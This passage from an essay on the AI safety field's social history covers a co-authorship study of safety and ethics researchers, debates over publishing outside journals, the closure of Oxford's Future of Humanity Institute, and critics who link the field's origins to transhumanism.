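Three of the four activities have clear precedents in the 1990s. The Extropians had a forum and circulated papers on it, and Hanson proposed in *Extropy* that people bet on disputed questions. The Extropians lacked the money for the fourth activity, prizes.

The study's description is convincing, but the study is limited as evidence of bad thinking. Ahmed told the podcast Overthink that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived effective altruist charity funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Researchers who start from that fund's grants will find people connected by effective altruism and may miss safety researchers with no ties to it. Ahmed is also a critic, who spoke on the podcast of institutions that "so quickly fell for this hype". Physicists also have jargon, gossip and trusted friends, so showing that safety researchers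 rely on these more than other scientists do would require studying both groups.

### Safety and ethics researchers at the same conferences

Roytburg and Miller tested the charge of insularity in a network study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They measured how often safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, who study matters such as bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use.

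They collected 102,329 papers from twelve other conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard those that did not belong. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics terms that were safety terms, so 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. Of these papers, 2,874 were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609 were mixed. The author network included the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

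Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. If people chose partners without regard to field, the figure would be about half. They also found that few people connect the two groups. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and 58 per cent of these chains ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors.

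The division is real, but the study makes it look deeper than it is. An author with only pure safety papers and an author with only pure ethics papers cannot have written a paper together, because it would count towards both their records. The 17 per cent of collaborations that cross the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records. Roytburg and Miller elsewhere classify 51 per cent of the network as mixed. Writing a paper together also makes two authors' scores more alike, which raises the share of collaborations that stay on one side, 83 per cent, whatever the authors' preferences.

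The finding that a few authors connect safety and ethics is weaker still. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent of authors still carried 52.9 per cent of the chains. The top 5 per cent carried 88.1 per cent with the real labels and 86.4 per cent with random ones. Nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people are connected to almost everyone, and would appear between any two groups. The share of safety–ethics pairs that can reach each other within five steps is a better measure. It was 16.9 per cent with the real labels and 21.5 per cent with shuffled ones, a moderate gap.

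The study left out preprints and forum posts, so all of these papers appeared in conference proceedings. Thousands of papers on safety now go through formal channels, and the two groups remain partly separate even there. Publishing outside the journals therefore cannot be the whole reason they are separate, although some of the twelve conferences, such as the one on fairness, accountability and transparency, mainly serve one group.

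The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI should count as safety research, whether the harm is biased hiring or a catastrophe. They observe that safety researchers often accept this definition when asked but then talk as if only catastrophes counted. This is partly because the writers of the 1990s started with extinction and superintelligence, and people who studied the harms of existing software had little reason to read them.

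### Insularity and scrutiny

A long essay in Transformer criticizes the field's insularity. Researchers, funders and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, friends and homes, and the essay argues that this can let a few ideas dominate without the scrutiny they deserve. Transformer published this criticism although its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the field's largest donors. Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

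Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, illustrates one cost of publishing outside the journals. Many newcomers to safety research work on it, and researchers in language processing complain that these newcomers ignore the established conferences and so reinvent existing methods. This is the old habit of citing a small circle, and it wastes effort even when the work is good. Some academics also distrust the community's manner. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Walker had met the same reaction among Canadian philosophers 25 years earlier.

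David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. He reported on LessWrong in 2023 that they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. Unfair reviewing was not among these reasons. Some insiders are harsher than the outsiders. *Against EA community received wisdom*, a post by a doctoral student at FHI, warned effective altruists not to put much trust in LessWrong or their own forum, and blamed a "rot" that it traced partly to wrong beliefs about peer review.

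Defenders reply that journals would have delayed the work or blocked it. Delay is well documented, since even the simulation argument took almost two years to reach print, but nobody has produced a rejected paper as evidence of blocking. Defenders can also point out that peer review in computer science works poorly. Overworked reviewers have handed so many papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, added a statement condemning the practice.

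They also say that open comment can be severe, and Karnofsky's attack on the Singularity Institute is an example. But its severity depends on who comments. A commenter on *Review AI Alignment posts*, a proposal for reviewing work on the forums, doubted that it would succeed because forum comments did not seem very good at engaging with details, and few commenters knew enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. The editors of the Alignment Journal similarly say that a few papers posted online attract deep scrutiny while most never get an expert review. These people like the forums and use them, so their testimony counts for more than a hostile outsider's. Hanson's growth paper had the same problem in 1998, when five people replied within a week but nobody checked the derivation.

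### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI tried to get around the problem by doing unconventional research inside a university. By the late 2010s it had about 40 staff, and Sandberg says its members had begun publishing regularly at AI conferences, partly because AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any real science. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

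Former members mostly blame the bureaucracy. One administrator counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg says that hiring senior people from outside philosophy was nearly impossible, and that a large part of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million grant went unspent. The AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the restrictions and has done well as an independent organisation.

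Ough also heard criticism of FHI. The institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, and had a reputation for being difficult. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that they did not put enough effort into university politics.

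A message Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23, also caused a scandal. In it he claimed that black people are less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear such a statement. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, found the message. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that it was about to become public and released it himself with an apology, which some of his own staff thought insensitive. Oxford suspended and investigated him, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

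The message came to light more than two years after the freeze began, so it cannot have caused the freeze, but it may have made the institute harder to rescue. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the closure had nothing to do with the message. In its public statement, the university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute. The head of the faculty declined to be interviewed, so most of the detailed testimony comes from people who lost their jobs or their colleagues.

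The dispute between Oxford and FHI was about hiring, money and paperwork. Neither side claims that Oxford objected to FHI's conclusions about AI or extinction. The Global Priorities Institute, a related body in the same faculty, outlasted FHI. Ough describes it as less zany and "more academically legible", a quality FHI's first researchers had felt pressure to show. A single comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that the faculty could tolerate the subject much more easily than the way FHI worked.

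### Transhumanist origins

Torres and others took Bostrom's message as evidence that longtermism has its roots in eugenics. In a 2022 *Wired* article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had already attacked effective altruism's influence on AI safety. In 2024 she and Torres argued that the race to build human-level AI grew out of related movements, including transhumanism, extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism, and that these descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Torres knows these circles well, having once written for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

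Part of this criticism is correct. Transhumanism did bring Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky together, and a transhumanist association did publish "Existential Risks". The usual reply is that an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. The idea that machines might threaten people also has origins outside transhumanism. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) traces the field's culture to both transhumanism and cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. It quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, published in *Science*, that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Good had raised the possibility of extermination a year earlier, and both men were writing decades before the Extropians.

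Critics who judge the work by its origins can also be careless with its arguments. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that *Superintelligence* never explains how a superintelligence would come about, although the book's subtitle lists "Paths" as a subject and Bostrom gives equations for the last stage. Grba also sees no reason why a program with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom argues instead that a machine might seek power and resources as a means to almost any purpose.

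An argument's origins do matter, though. If only people who share a hope have examined it, its survival is weak evidence that it is sound. That was a fair complaint about the Extropians list and the early *Journal of Transhumanism*, but it lost some of its force when Chalmers's critics responded in 2012.

The field's origins can also shape its definitions. Grba makes a much stronger point when he notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper lists a future in which people live sustainably but never advance technologically as an existential catastrophe, alongside nuclear annihilation. Bostrom classed this future as a "crunch". A reader who doesn't share the transhumanist goal has no reason to call it a catastrophe, and can reject that label while still accepting everything Bostrom wrote about extinction.
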